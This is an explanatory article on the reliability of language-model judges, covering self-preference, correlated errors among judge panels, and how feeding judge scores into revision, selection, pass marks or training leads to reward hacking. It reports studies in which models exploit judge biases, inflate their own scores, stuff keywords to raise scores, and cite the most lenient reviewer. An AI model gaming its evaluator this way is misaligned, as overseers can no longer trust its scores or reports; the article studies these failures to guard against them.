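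Recognition probably doesn't fully explain self-preference, because judges also favour answers written by sibling models. The medical study's test with visible names is harder to interpret. Showing the names slightly reduced self-preference, when it should have increased it if self-preference depended on knowing who wrote an answer. But the names would have added no information if the judge already recognized its own answers by their style.

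Another explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Predictable text has high token probabilities and therefore low perplexity. Awuni and colleagues found that the average log-probability a judge assigned per token was −0.69 for answers from its own family and −1.38 for the others, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

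They then added predictability to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length. The coefficient for belonging to the same family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

This doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. In this kind of regression, adding a variable can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. Shared training data could also make an answer more predictable and more highly rated without one causing the other. And a judge may find an answer predictable because it is correct and clearly written, in which case a high score is reasonable.

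Wataoka and colleagues provide some evidence that self-preference comes from familiarity rather than recognition. Most of the judges they tested favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, and for most of them it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. They couldn't test this for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because they had no access to its probabilities.

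A better test would change how familiar a text is while keeping its quality the same. Chen and colleagues came close to this by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same new style. Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points with an "attractive" style, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9 with a humorous one. Style therefore seems to matter, but DeepSeek-V3 may also have improved the weaker answers, and an inaccurate judge looks less biased when the two answers are closer in quality.

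### Judges and their students

Judges can also favour models that have learned from them. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on text from a stronger one. If the stronger model then judges its student, it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (2025), named after this problem, reports a clear bias in each judge towards its own student. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for some types of question. It was also hard to detect, especially on subjective questions.

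A team might train an open-weight model to write reports using thousands of examples from GPT-5, then use GPT-5 to score the model's reports. This evaluation isn't independent, though it looks that way because the writer and judge have different names and developers. Outsiders often can't check for this because developers don't always publish where their training data came from.

Shared training data may also explain some family preferences. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), Koyama, Wada and colleagues had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score their own and each other's captions. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were, they found that all 12 models favoured their own captions and some related models favoured each other's. They suggest that the related models share training data and components, but they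 didn't test this directly.

Training two models on the same data can make self-preference seem to disappear. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations, their self-preference relative to each other fell to 2.1 and 1.1 points, respectively. The models may have become less biased, or they may have started to write alike, in which case both could still favour their shared style over a third model's.

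### Whether yes-or-no criteria help

A precise criterion should leave less room for bias than a general impression. Pombal and colleagues tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas. Twelve models judged their own and each other's answers. The researchers measured how often each judge passed an answer on a criterion that the answer had failed. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

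On 541 prompts with instructions of this kind, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most were only slightly above it, and only two of the results were statistically reliable. The effect was much larger for some judges on programming problems, where each criterion was whether the code would pass a particular test. GPT-5's verdicts were correct 97% of the time, but its ratio was about 20, meaning it was far more likely to make a mistake when its own code had failed.

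This may come from repeated errors rather than favouritism. If GPT-5 misinterprets a problem when it writes the code, it may misinterpret it in the same way when it judges the code. The same could happen with a research report, since a model that fails to identify something the report needs will probably also fail to flag the omission. Whatever the cause, the judge is least reliable on the mistakes its own model makes.

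Pombal and colleagues also tested for self-preference on HealthBench, where many of the criteria require judgment. There was no answer key, so they used a majority vote of five models as the reference. Self-preference changed the models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 scored itself about four points higher than a panel did. The bias was stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit, which is a concern for rubrics with penalties, like the one in *ResearchRubrics*. It was also stronger for communication than for accuracy. Several judges, including Llama 4 Maverick, graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

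Yes-or-no criteria reduce self-preference in some cases but don't remove it. Pombal and colleagues found considerably less self-preference with criteria than with pairwise judging, perhaps because a judge can more easily recognize its own answer when it sees two together. Scoring one answer at a time on a numerical scale worked about as well as criteria.

### When the bias is small

A judge can have a larger problem than self-preference. In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models try to work out the main idea of a published paper by asking yes-or-no questions about it. Three judges then rated each model's guess against the real idea on a scale from 1 to 10.

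To separate self-preference from leniency, Gao and colleagues compared each judge's ratings with the average of the other two judges' ratings. Gemma rated its own family 1.51 points above that average and all the other models 1.21 points above it, so its self-preference was only 0.30 points, much less than its general leniency. Self-preference was 0.17 points for the Qwen judge and 0.33 points for the GPT judge.

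The judges in this study could see the correct idea, which probably left them less room for favoritism. People who use an LLM to judge a research report usually have no correct answer to give it.

Even a small self-preference can change a ranking, whereas equal leniency toward all models does not. If a judge rates only its own family 0.3 points too high, that family may rank above a slightly better competitor.

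### Why a different judge is only a partial cure

Using a judge from another developer, or a panel of several, avoids the most direct form of self-preference, but models from different developers still share many errors. Awuni and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favour models that are functionally similar to them, so this bias extends beyond a model's own output.

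Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a panel really has. Nine judges from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each question, 100 people had also given an answer, and the most common one counted as correct. Kohli calculated the number of effective votes with the formula

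$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors are independent, $\bar{\phi}$ is 0 and nine judges count as nine votes. If all the judges make the same errors, $\bar{\phi}$ is 1 and they count as one.

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges would hardly help, because at this correlation a panel of any size would count as no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

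The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel because nobody knows in advance which judge will be best. The panel was still better than a judge picked at random on the original questions, where the average judge was right 67.5% of the time.

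Even when all nine judges on the panel gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time. Nine independent judges would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

Some of the questions were ambiguous, and a "wrong" answer may just be one that most people didn't choose. To account for this, Kohli grouped the questions by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only about 7% of the gap between expected and actual accuracy. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Answering these questions is very different from grading a report, but when the judges had to choose the better of two answers instead, the panel still had only about two effective votes.

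Panels reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five judges from different families showed less of it than its individual members and was at least as accurate. Koyama and colleagues also reduced the bias by combining several models' scores. The other judges didn't share a model's preference for its own work, so that preference had less influence on the result.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of this approach. In its tests on Arena-Hard, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 90% above to 38% below the ratings from other judges. Biases in opposite directions can partly cancel out, but if most judges prefer long answers, for example, their average will still favour long answers. Zhang and colleagues warn that their own method, which adjusts each judge to agree more closely with the others, could reinforce such a bias.

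In the medical study, doubling the length of an answer went with an improvement of 1.31 places in its rank, slightly more than the average self-preference of 1.22. Longer answers may have been more complete, so this may not all be bias. But if part of it is a bias toward length that the judges share, adding judges from other families won't remove it.

A panel is therefore useful for checking whether one judge favours its own family, but it is poor at finding errors that most models make. An evaluator needs evidence that doesn't come from a similar model to find those errors, such as a specialist's assessment or the result of a program that can check the answer.

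### Anthropic's research index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which the company acknowledges is a limitation.

The judges in this case decide who led a piece of work, not how good it is, so we can't apply the bias figures from other studies directly. If they overestimate Claude's role, the true share is lower than 26%. They could also underestimate it, since some judges underrate their own models.

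The increase from under 1% to 26% may be more reliable than the percentages themselves. If Anthropic used the same judge and instructions every month, a constant bias would probably not explain the increase. If it changed the judge, some of the increase could come from that change. To check, Anthropic could have another developer's model and some independent researchers rate a sample of the same projects. The researchers' ratings would be more informative, because the other model could share Claude's errors.

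## What happens when the score feeds back into the writing

Suppose a judge overrates confident prose. This does limited damage if the score only informs a reader. But if the writer model uses the score to improve its reports, it will write more confidently, and the judge will rate the reports higher even if nothing else about them has changed. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is part of a broader problem called over-optimization, which is pushing a score up until it stops tracking quality.

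A score can feed back into the writing in four ways. A system can revise a draft until the judge scores it high enough, keep the best-scored of several drafts, release only reports that reach a pass mark, or train the writer model on the score.

### Revising a draft until the judge is satisfied

Revision optimizes a single text. The writer model itself doesn't change, but it rewrites the text repeatedly, guided by the judge's scores and comments.

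Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this feedback loop on 23 personal essays from college applications. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both author and judge. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Three people scored each version with the same rubric, and nobody saw more than one version from the same series of revisions.

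GPT-3.5's scores for the original essays were close to the human scores. Its scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the problem was less severe because people preferred the later versions of its essays to the earlier ones.

In one published example, the author model revised a story about a student who learned to lead a choral speaking team. It changed "The wind was howling so loudly" to "The wind howled relentlessly" and added a closing passage that spelled out the lesson. After two revisions, the judge had raised its score for depth from 6 to 9 and for detail from 5 to 9, though the story was essentially the same.

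A general bias toward such prose explains at most part of the inflation. When Pan and colleagues had another copy of the GPT-3.5 judge score each essay without the earlier versions and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between judge and humans was also statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of previous rounds. They suggest that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. But with only 23 essays per setting, they could have missed a moderate gap. Scoring each version in a fresh session seems sensible, but it can't correct errors that the judge makes in every session.

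In another early study, *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), six models revised their own translations, short texts and solutions to mathematics problems. Each model kept a revision only if it scored the revision higher than the previous version, so its score could only rise, whether or not the quality improved.

The translation scores ran from −25 (many serious errors) to 0 (perfect). A graduate student scored a sample of the translations from Yoruba. GPT-4 had overrated its first versions by an average of 8.1 points and its versions after ten rounds of revision by 14.6. Gemini's overrating grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in quality, though an automatic measure suggested that the translations had become more fluent.

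One sentence was about mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Two revisions later, it had "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", which is just as wrong. The human score was −11 both times, but GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0. These models date from 2023 or early 2024 and were weak in some of the languages, so the figures probably overstate the problem for current models. But the models were tested with a rule that kept only higher-scoring revisions, and any system with that rule could have the same problem.

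The writer model's instructions can also be revised to raise the score, and a fault introduced there spreads to everything the model writes afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically rewrote a prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge heavily weighted certain keywords, so the program changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of them, which raised the score but added no meaning.

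The same project had also over-optimized the judge. Its developers adjusted the judge's prompt on 15 test cases until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but agreement fell to 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the full set included those 15 and all cases counted equally, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

### Keeping the best of several drafts

When a system writes several drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in quality depends on how closely the score and quality are related.

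Let $S$ be a draft's score and $Q$ its true quality, both measured in standard deviations from the average draft, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. If both follow a joint normal distribution, a draft with score $s$ has an expected quality of $\rho s$. The expected quality of the chosen draft is therefore

$$E[Q_{\text{best}}] = \rho \, m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected highest score among $n$ independent drafts. For 16 drafts, $m_n$ is about 1.77. With a correlation of 0.4, the best-scored draft is 1.77 standard deviations above average in score but only 0.71 above average in quality.

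A correlation of 0.4 between judge and expert scores is realistic. In the ScholarQA-CS2 study, Kendall's tau between the two was 0.25 for individual reports, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 if the scores are normally distributed and have no ties.

Now suppose that the score also has a correlation of 0.5 with a style that the judge finds familiar, and that this style is independent of quality. The same formula applies to style, so the chosen draft is 0.88 standard deviations above average in familiarity. Selection has changed the style more than the quality:

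| Number of drafts | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in familiar style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

In this model, selection still helps on average, and more drafts never lower the expected quality. But with 16 drafts, the chosen one would be worse than the average draft about 23% of the time.

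The size of the gain also depends on how much the drafts vary in quality. If the standard deviation is half a point on a ten-point scale, a gain of 0.71 standard deviations is only about a third of a point. The correlation may also be lower than 0.4 when the same model writes all the drafts, because they tend to be close in quality. REFLECT's judges also did worse with several versions than with two.

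Selection can reduce quality only if at least one of the assumptions fails. For example, better reports may generally contain more precise figures, but the few drafts with the most figures may have invented them. A score that rewards precise figures would then track quality among ordinary drafts but not among the highest-scoring ones. With more drafts, the system is more likely to find such a case.

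Xu and colleagues had three open-weight models choose the best of their own translations, and measured how much the models overrated the ones they chose. When the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, the average overrating rose from 8.8 to 20.9 points for LLaMA2-7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeek's model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to self-bias, but random errors would have a similar effect, because the highest score is likely to belong to a translation that the judge overrated by chance. Having people or an unrelated judge score the chosen translation again gives a more accurate estimate of its quality.

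### Releasing only what passes a mark

With a pass mark, readers see only the reports that the judge scored high enough. Whether this improves the collection depends on how many weak reports the judge accepts and how many there were to begin with.

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, proposes ideas for machine learning research, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. The first version's reviewer, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), made the right decision on 70% of 500 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022. Human reviewers had reached 73% in an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS.

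Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, tested a newer reviewer that writes five reviews and then bases a decision on them. They conclude that it performs about as well as people. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 69% for conferences from 2017 to 2024, compared with 66% for people. But it made very different errors:

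| Reviewer | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (NeurIPS 2021) | 17% of weak papers | 52% of good papers | 73% |
| Automated reviewer | 45% of weak papers | 17% of good papers | 65% |

"Good" here means the conference accepted the paper. The reviewer's overall accuracy was no higher than if it had rejected every paper.

Suppose a system produces 100 papers, of which 10 are good. At these error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 good papers and 40 weak ones, so about one in six accepted papers would be good. Human reviewers would accept about 5 good papers and 15 weak ones, or one good paper in four. Balanced accuracy does not reflect this difference because it weights both kinds of error equally, even though most of the papers are weak.

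Repeated attempts make a pass mark less effective. If a weak paper had an independent 45% chance of passing each time, 95% of weak papers would pass within five attempts. Judges tend to repeat their errors, so fewer would pass if they were resubmitted unchanged. But a writer model that revises after each rejection may eventually produce a version that the judge wrongly accepts.

The AI Scientist's reviewer wasn't always lenient. In an independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), it recommended rejecting all seven papers the system wrote. The evaluators found its reviews well structured and plausible but too shallow for academic use. The rejections may have been right, but they don't show that the reviewer can distinguish good papers from bad ones, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same result.

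### Training the writer on the score

Training on a judge's scores changes the writer model itself. In a typical method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. After thousands of steps, the model may write in ways that were rare or absent when someone first tested the judge.

The problem predates rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained against a learned reward model while a second, "gold" reward model measured the real objective. Beyond a certain point, further training lowered the gold score.

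Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

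Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated how many of them all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Wrongly credited gains, medicine | Wrongly credited gains, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76–83% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

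Some new credits will be wrong even if the model isn't exploiting the judge, because the judge makes random errors. The increase is better evidence of over-optimization. It also shows that a judge's agreement rate before training can be a poor guide to how it will perform once a model has learned from the judge's mistakes.

On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The score GPT-4o mini gave it kept rising, so a team that watched only that score would have had no reason to stop. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge was still improving at the end.

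The judge wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally common. It accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a related point instead of the one required. An example of the first error would be passing a report that gives the market size for only one year when the criterion asks for both 2024 and 2025. Both training judges made these errors in similar proportions, but GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many.

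Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that doesn't need another judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its context, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns what the rubric rewards. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

### When the rubric is the problem

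A stronger judge didn't completely solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

On a scale of 1 to 7, the judges without a rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers had become longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

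The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to correctness or things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the errors it might contain. Coverage checklists for research reports have the same weakness.

All these verdicts came from models, and each setup had only one training run. But LLM judges usually favour longer text, so length bias doesn't explain why they preferred the shorter answers here.

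In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to the training score so they could study it. An answer received an extra 0.5 points if it had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The researchers recorded the score without the bonus separately.

They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight runs, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to exploit the bias, perhaps because the feature was too rare in its answers.

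The exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to begin sooner when the feature appeared more often in good answers early in training, presumably because the model learned both together. A short trial run could therefore miss a bias that appears later.

The effect on quality could be large. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The researchers chose the size of the bonus, so these figures don't measure how much harm an ordinary judge's biases would do.

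Another LLM judge may not detect the damage. In the instruction-following runs, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored lower than the one trained without it on a related benchmark (23.7 versus 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 versus 8.5), where an LLM judge compares answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the second judge also favored the habits the model had learned.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

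One response is to change the rubric as the writer model learns. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train an open-weight model with eight billion parameters to write long answers with citations.

Before training, a rubric-writing model receives web search results for each question and writes initial criteria, which remain in use throughout. At each training step, DR Tulu writes several answers. The rubric-writing model compares them and adds criteria that reward newly discovered information or penalize unwanted behavior, such as copying passages word for word from a source, which is an easy way to raise citation precision.

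The number of added criteria would grow quickly, so the system keeps the ones that separate the answers best and removes those on which every answer gets the same score, since they provide no training signal. But this can discard an important criterion that every answer fails, such as one that requires an objection none of them mention.

Removing the added criteria lowered the average score on a set of benchmarks by up to two points, and the difference grew during training. The information used to write the initial criteria also affected scores. In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, the average score rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with criteria based on search results, to 55.6 with criteria a model wrote without searching, and to 54.8 with one general rubric. The general rubric raised the score on ScholarQA-CS2 by seven points but lowered it on the other three benchmarks. Shao and colleagues also found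 that a higher training reward didn't always improve benchmark results.

Simpler methods can make a rubric harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* describes one that randomly omits some criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. The paper's own method looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts. Random omission may stop a model from relying on one badly worded criterion, but it can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

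### When feedback improves the writing

Despite these problems, AI feedback can make a model better. DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks of long answers rose from 54.5 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it. That was slightly above the average for OpenAI's deep research agent, and DR Tulu cost about a thousandth as much per question.

LLM judges also score these benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect preferences they share with the training judge. Short questions with known answers are a better test. DR Tulu's average accuracy on three sets of such questions rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, even though this stage of training used only questions that require long answers.

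Shao and colleagues also tried a nearly closed loop, with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built DR Tulu from, as both judge and rubric writer. They report an average gain of 4.4 points after 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 when GPT models filled these roles. The published starting average of 53.9 seems to be a mistake, and the individual scores imply gains of 3.9 and 5.1 instead. Either way, a model can learn from a judge that is no stronger than the model was before training.

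Almost all of the gain with the Qwen judge came from ScholarQA-CS2, where the score rose from 72.3 to 85.3. The other three benchmarks improved by 0.1 to 1.6 points. Half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score depends on citations, which a judge can check against the cited text, so the larger gain there fits the idea that feedback works best on claims that can be checked. The evidence isn't conclusive, because turning off a separate reward for citations made little difference in another run.

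Xu and colleagues' translations are a clearer example. When they replaced a model's own feedback with feedback from a program that had a correct translation, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved over five rounds. The program gave the location, type and severity of each error but not the correction. With this feedback, GPT-4's sentence about the mice was almost right after two revisions, and its human score rose from −11 to −1.

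In this case, the judge had information that the writer lacked. A judge of research reports can have the same advantage if it opens the cited pages, reruns a calculation or uses an expert's notes. The writer model can learn much less from a judge that has only the report and a general rubric.

### Can a judge measure a system that contains it?

Researchers who evaluate search engines have raised a more fundamental objection to automatic judges. Traditionally, people decide which documents are relevant to a query, and an engine scores well if it ranks those documents near the top. An LLM can make these decisions more cheaply. But if it is good enough for that, a developer can also build it into the search engine to rank the results. The engine's ranking will then match the judge's decisions and get an excellent score even when those decisions are wrong, while a better engine will lose points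 wherever its ranking correctly differs from them.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raised this circularity problem early. Soboroff later opposed the practice altogether in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), Clarke and Dietz responded to Upadhyay and colleagues' claim that LLM assessment could replace human assessment. They built a system to exploit the automatic measure and simulated what would happen to the rankings if every search engine used the judge to order its final results.

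The same thing could happen with research reports. If a benchmark publishes its judge and rubric, a developer can write 16 drafts of each report and submit the one the judge scores highest. The developer's score would rise much more than the quality of its reports, and competitors would have to do the same to keep up.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* gives two possible replies. The first is that the judge may be too expensive to build into the system, though the paper acknowledges that a search engine could use an expensive judge on a few of the most promising documents. This reply is even weaker for reports. Judging 16 drafts with *DEER*, at $0.50 to $1 each, would cost $8 to $16, which many developers could afford.

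The second, stronger reply is that the judge may have information the system lacks. This applies to benchmarks that keep expert guidance or a reference report secret. A developer can't copy such a judge just by using the same model. But the protection weakens if the developer can submit many versions and see their scores, because they can learn something about the hidden criteria from each score.

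Using the same judge to guide the writing and to evaluate it is harmful only where the judge is wrong, because the system then adopts the judge's errors and the evaluation can't detect them. A program that checks mathematical proofs can be part of a system that writes them and still measure whether the proofs are valid, because its verdicts are reliable. The problem is serious for long reports, where judges and experts often disagree, but it may hardly matter for a narrow check such as whether a quotation appears in its source.

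### Systems that write and review research papers

Automated research systems can combine several of these loops. Yamada and colleagues used their automated reviewer to compare versions of the AI Scientist and found that newer models and more computing power led to higher-scoring papers. They also submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop, where the human reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones.

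One paper received an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team had picked the most promising results at each stage, so these scores are weak evidence of how good the system's typical paper is. The team's own researchers thought none of the three would meet the main conference's standard. Still, the workshop provided evidence that didn't depend on the automated reviewer.

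*AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises a paper up to five times in response to an AI reviewer. Its developers first compared the reviewer's scores with those of conference reviewers, because any apparent improvement would be meaningless if the AI reviewer consistently rewarded the wrong changes. They also obtained separate reviews that the writer model never saw, which can show whether a revision merely addressed one review's complaints. If the same model writes both sets of reviews, though, both will probably miss the same problems.

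In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied a loop that failed in a different way. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and the other on a method for detecting changes in data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

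The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticized the choice of data, the unclear writing, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

While it worked, each agent could get feedback from three outside reviewing tools and from an internal reviewer, a separate copy of the model that saw the finished document but not how it was produced. In fifteen rounds, the internal reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed the most serious ones among many minor complaints.

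The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. When the reviewers disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, and cited its favourable verdict in their final reports. Averaging the reviews would have avoided this, but it wouldn't have improved the research.

The agents seem to have lacked the judgment to act on criticism that was largely right. They stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why they failed to act. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The internal reviewer's scores didn't rise to a false acceptance, which is what simple over-optimization might have produced.

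Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case training on the models' reviews could lead to rapid progress. But the study covers only two papers, both poor, so it can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one. The experts also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

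## Keeping the judge advisory

A judge's errors spread through revision, selection, pass marks and training because a program acts on the scores. When scores are advisory, no program acts on them, so a wrong score can do harm only by misleading a person who has the report in front of them.

Suppose a consultancy uses a deep research agent to write market reports and an LLM judge to assess them. An advisory arrangement might have four steps:

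1. The analyst responsible for a report reads it and records a provisional verdict ("send", "revise" or "reject") with a short reason.
2. The analyst then sees the judge's objections, each beside the passage it concerns. If an objection is about a citation, the relevant text from the source appears too. The score comes last.
3. The analyst makes the final decision and gives a reason if it differs from the provisional one.
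4. The system logs the report, the judge's model version, prompt and full reply, both of the analyst's verdicts and the time between them.

No program may use the judge's score to release, discard or sort reports, to choose between drafts, to request another version from the writer model, or to train that model.

FeedbackWriter, a tool for grading student essays, gives people similar control. Teaching assistants can adopt, edit or discard each AI comment, change which text it highlights and adjust its verdict on a rubric criterion. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) describes a randomized study of the tool with 354 economics students and 11 teaching assistants, in which the teaching assistants made the final decisions.

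### Which loops this cuts

The arrangement removes the automatic step from all four loops, but people can put it back:

| Loop | What advisory use removes | How people can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Revising a draft | A program that requests new versions until the score is high enough | Someone keeps asking for changes until the score rises |
| Choosing among drafts | Automatic selection of the highest score | Someone reads only the draft with the highest score |
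| Pass mark | Automatic release | A busy reader approves everything above 7 |
| Training | The score as a reward | A developer trains the writer model on verdicts that people gave after seeing the score |

The training loop is the easiest to restore by accident. If readers adjust their verdicts towards the judge's score, their final verdicts partly reflect the judge's preferences. A developer who trains the writer model on those verdicts teaches it these preferences, even though the training data comes from people. The provisional verdicts are safer to train on because readers gave them before seeing the score.

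Revising a report to raise the judge's score takes little skill. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes "paper laundering", in which an LLM receives a research paper and an AI review of it, then rewrites the paper cosmetically to get a higher score without changing the science. The paper calls this kind of gaming trivial. An analyst could do the same to a market report by pasting the judge's comments into a chatbot.

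A team can reduce the temptation to revise for the score by giving the person who revises a report only the judge's objections. An objection such as "The 2025 market figure has no source" shows them what to fix, whereas a score of 6 mostly encourages them to aim for a 7. Managers can stop the score from being advisory if they set a target for its average, because analysts then have a reason to care about it whatever they think of the reports.

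### Do people adopt a score they see first?

In the MT-Bench voting, people voted before they saw GPT-4's judgments, and were then willing to change about a third of the votes on which it disagreed with them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when people instead see a model's suggestions before they decide.

In one study, 410 crowdworkers labelled quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes about health and vaccination, using a list of 20 themes. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. One version stated that the suggestions came from AI, but this evidently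 did little to reduce their influence.

This changed what the data seemed to show. The workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 19 quotes with suggestions, but in only 4 without them.

Reviewing suggestions didn't save time either. Workers took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though they spent some of the extra time rating the suggestions. They also felt more confident in their answers when they had suggestions.

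Some of the new labels may have been correct, because a suggestion can remind people of a theme they overlooked, but the experiment can't show how many. Crowdworkers may also defer to suggestions more than specialists would, particularly on a task this ambiguous.

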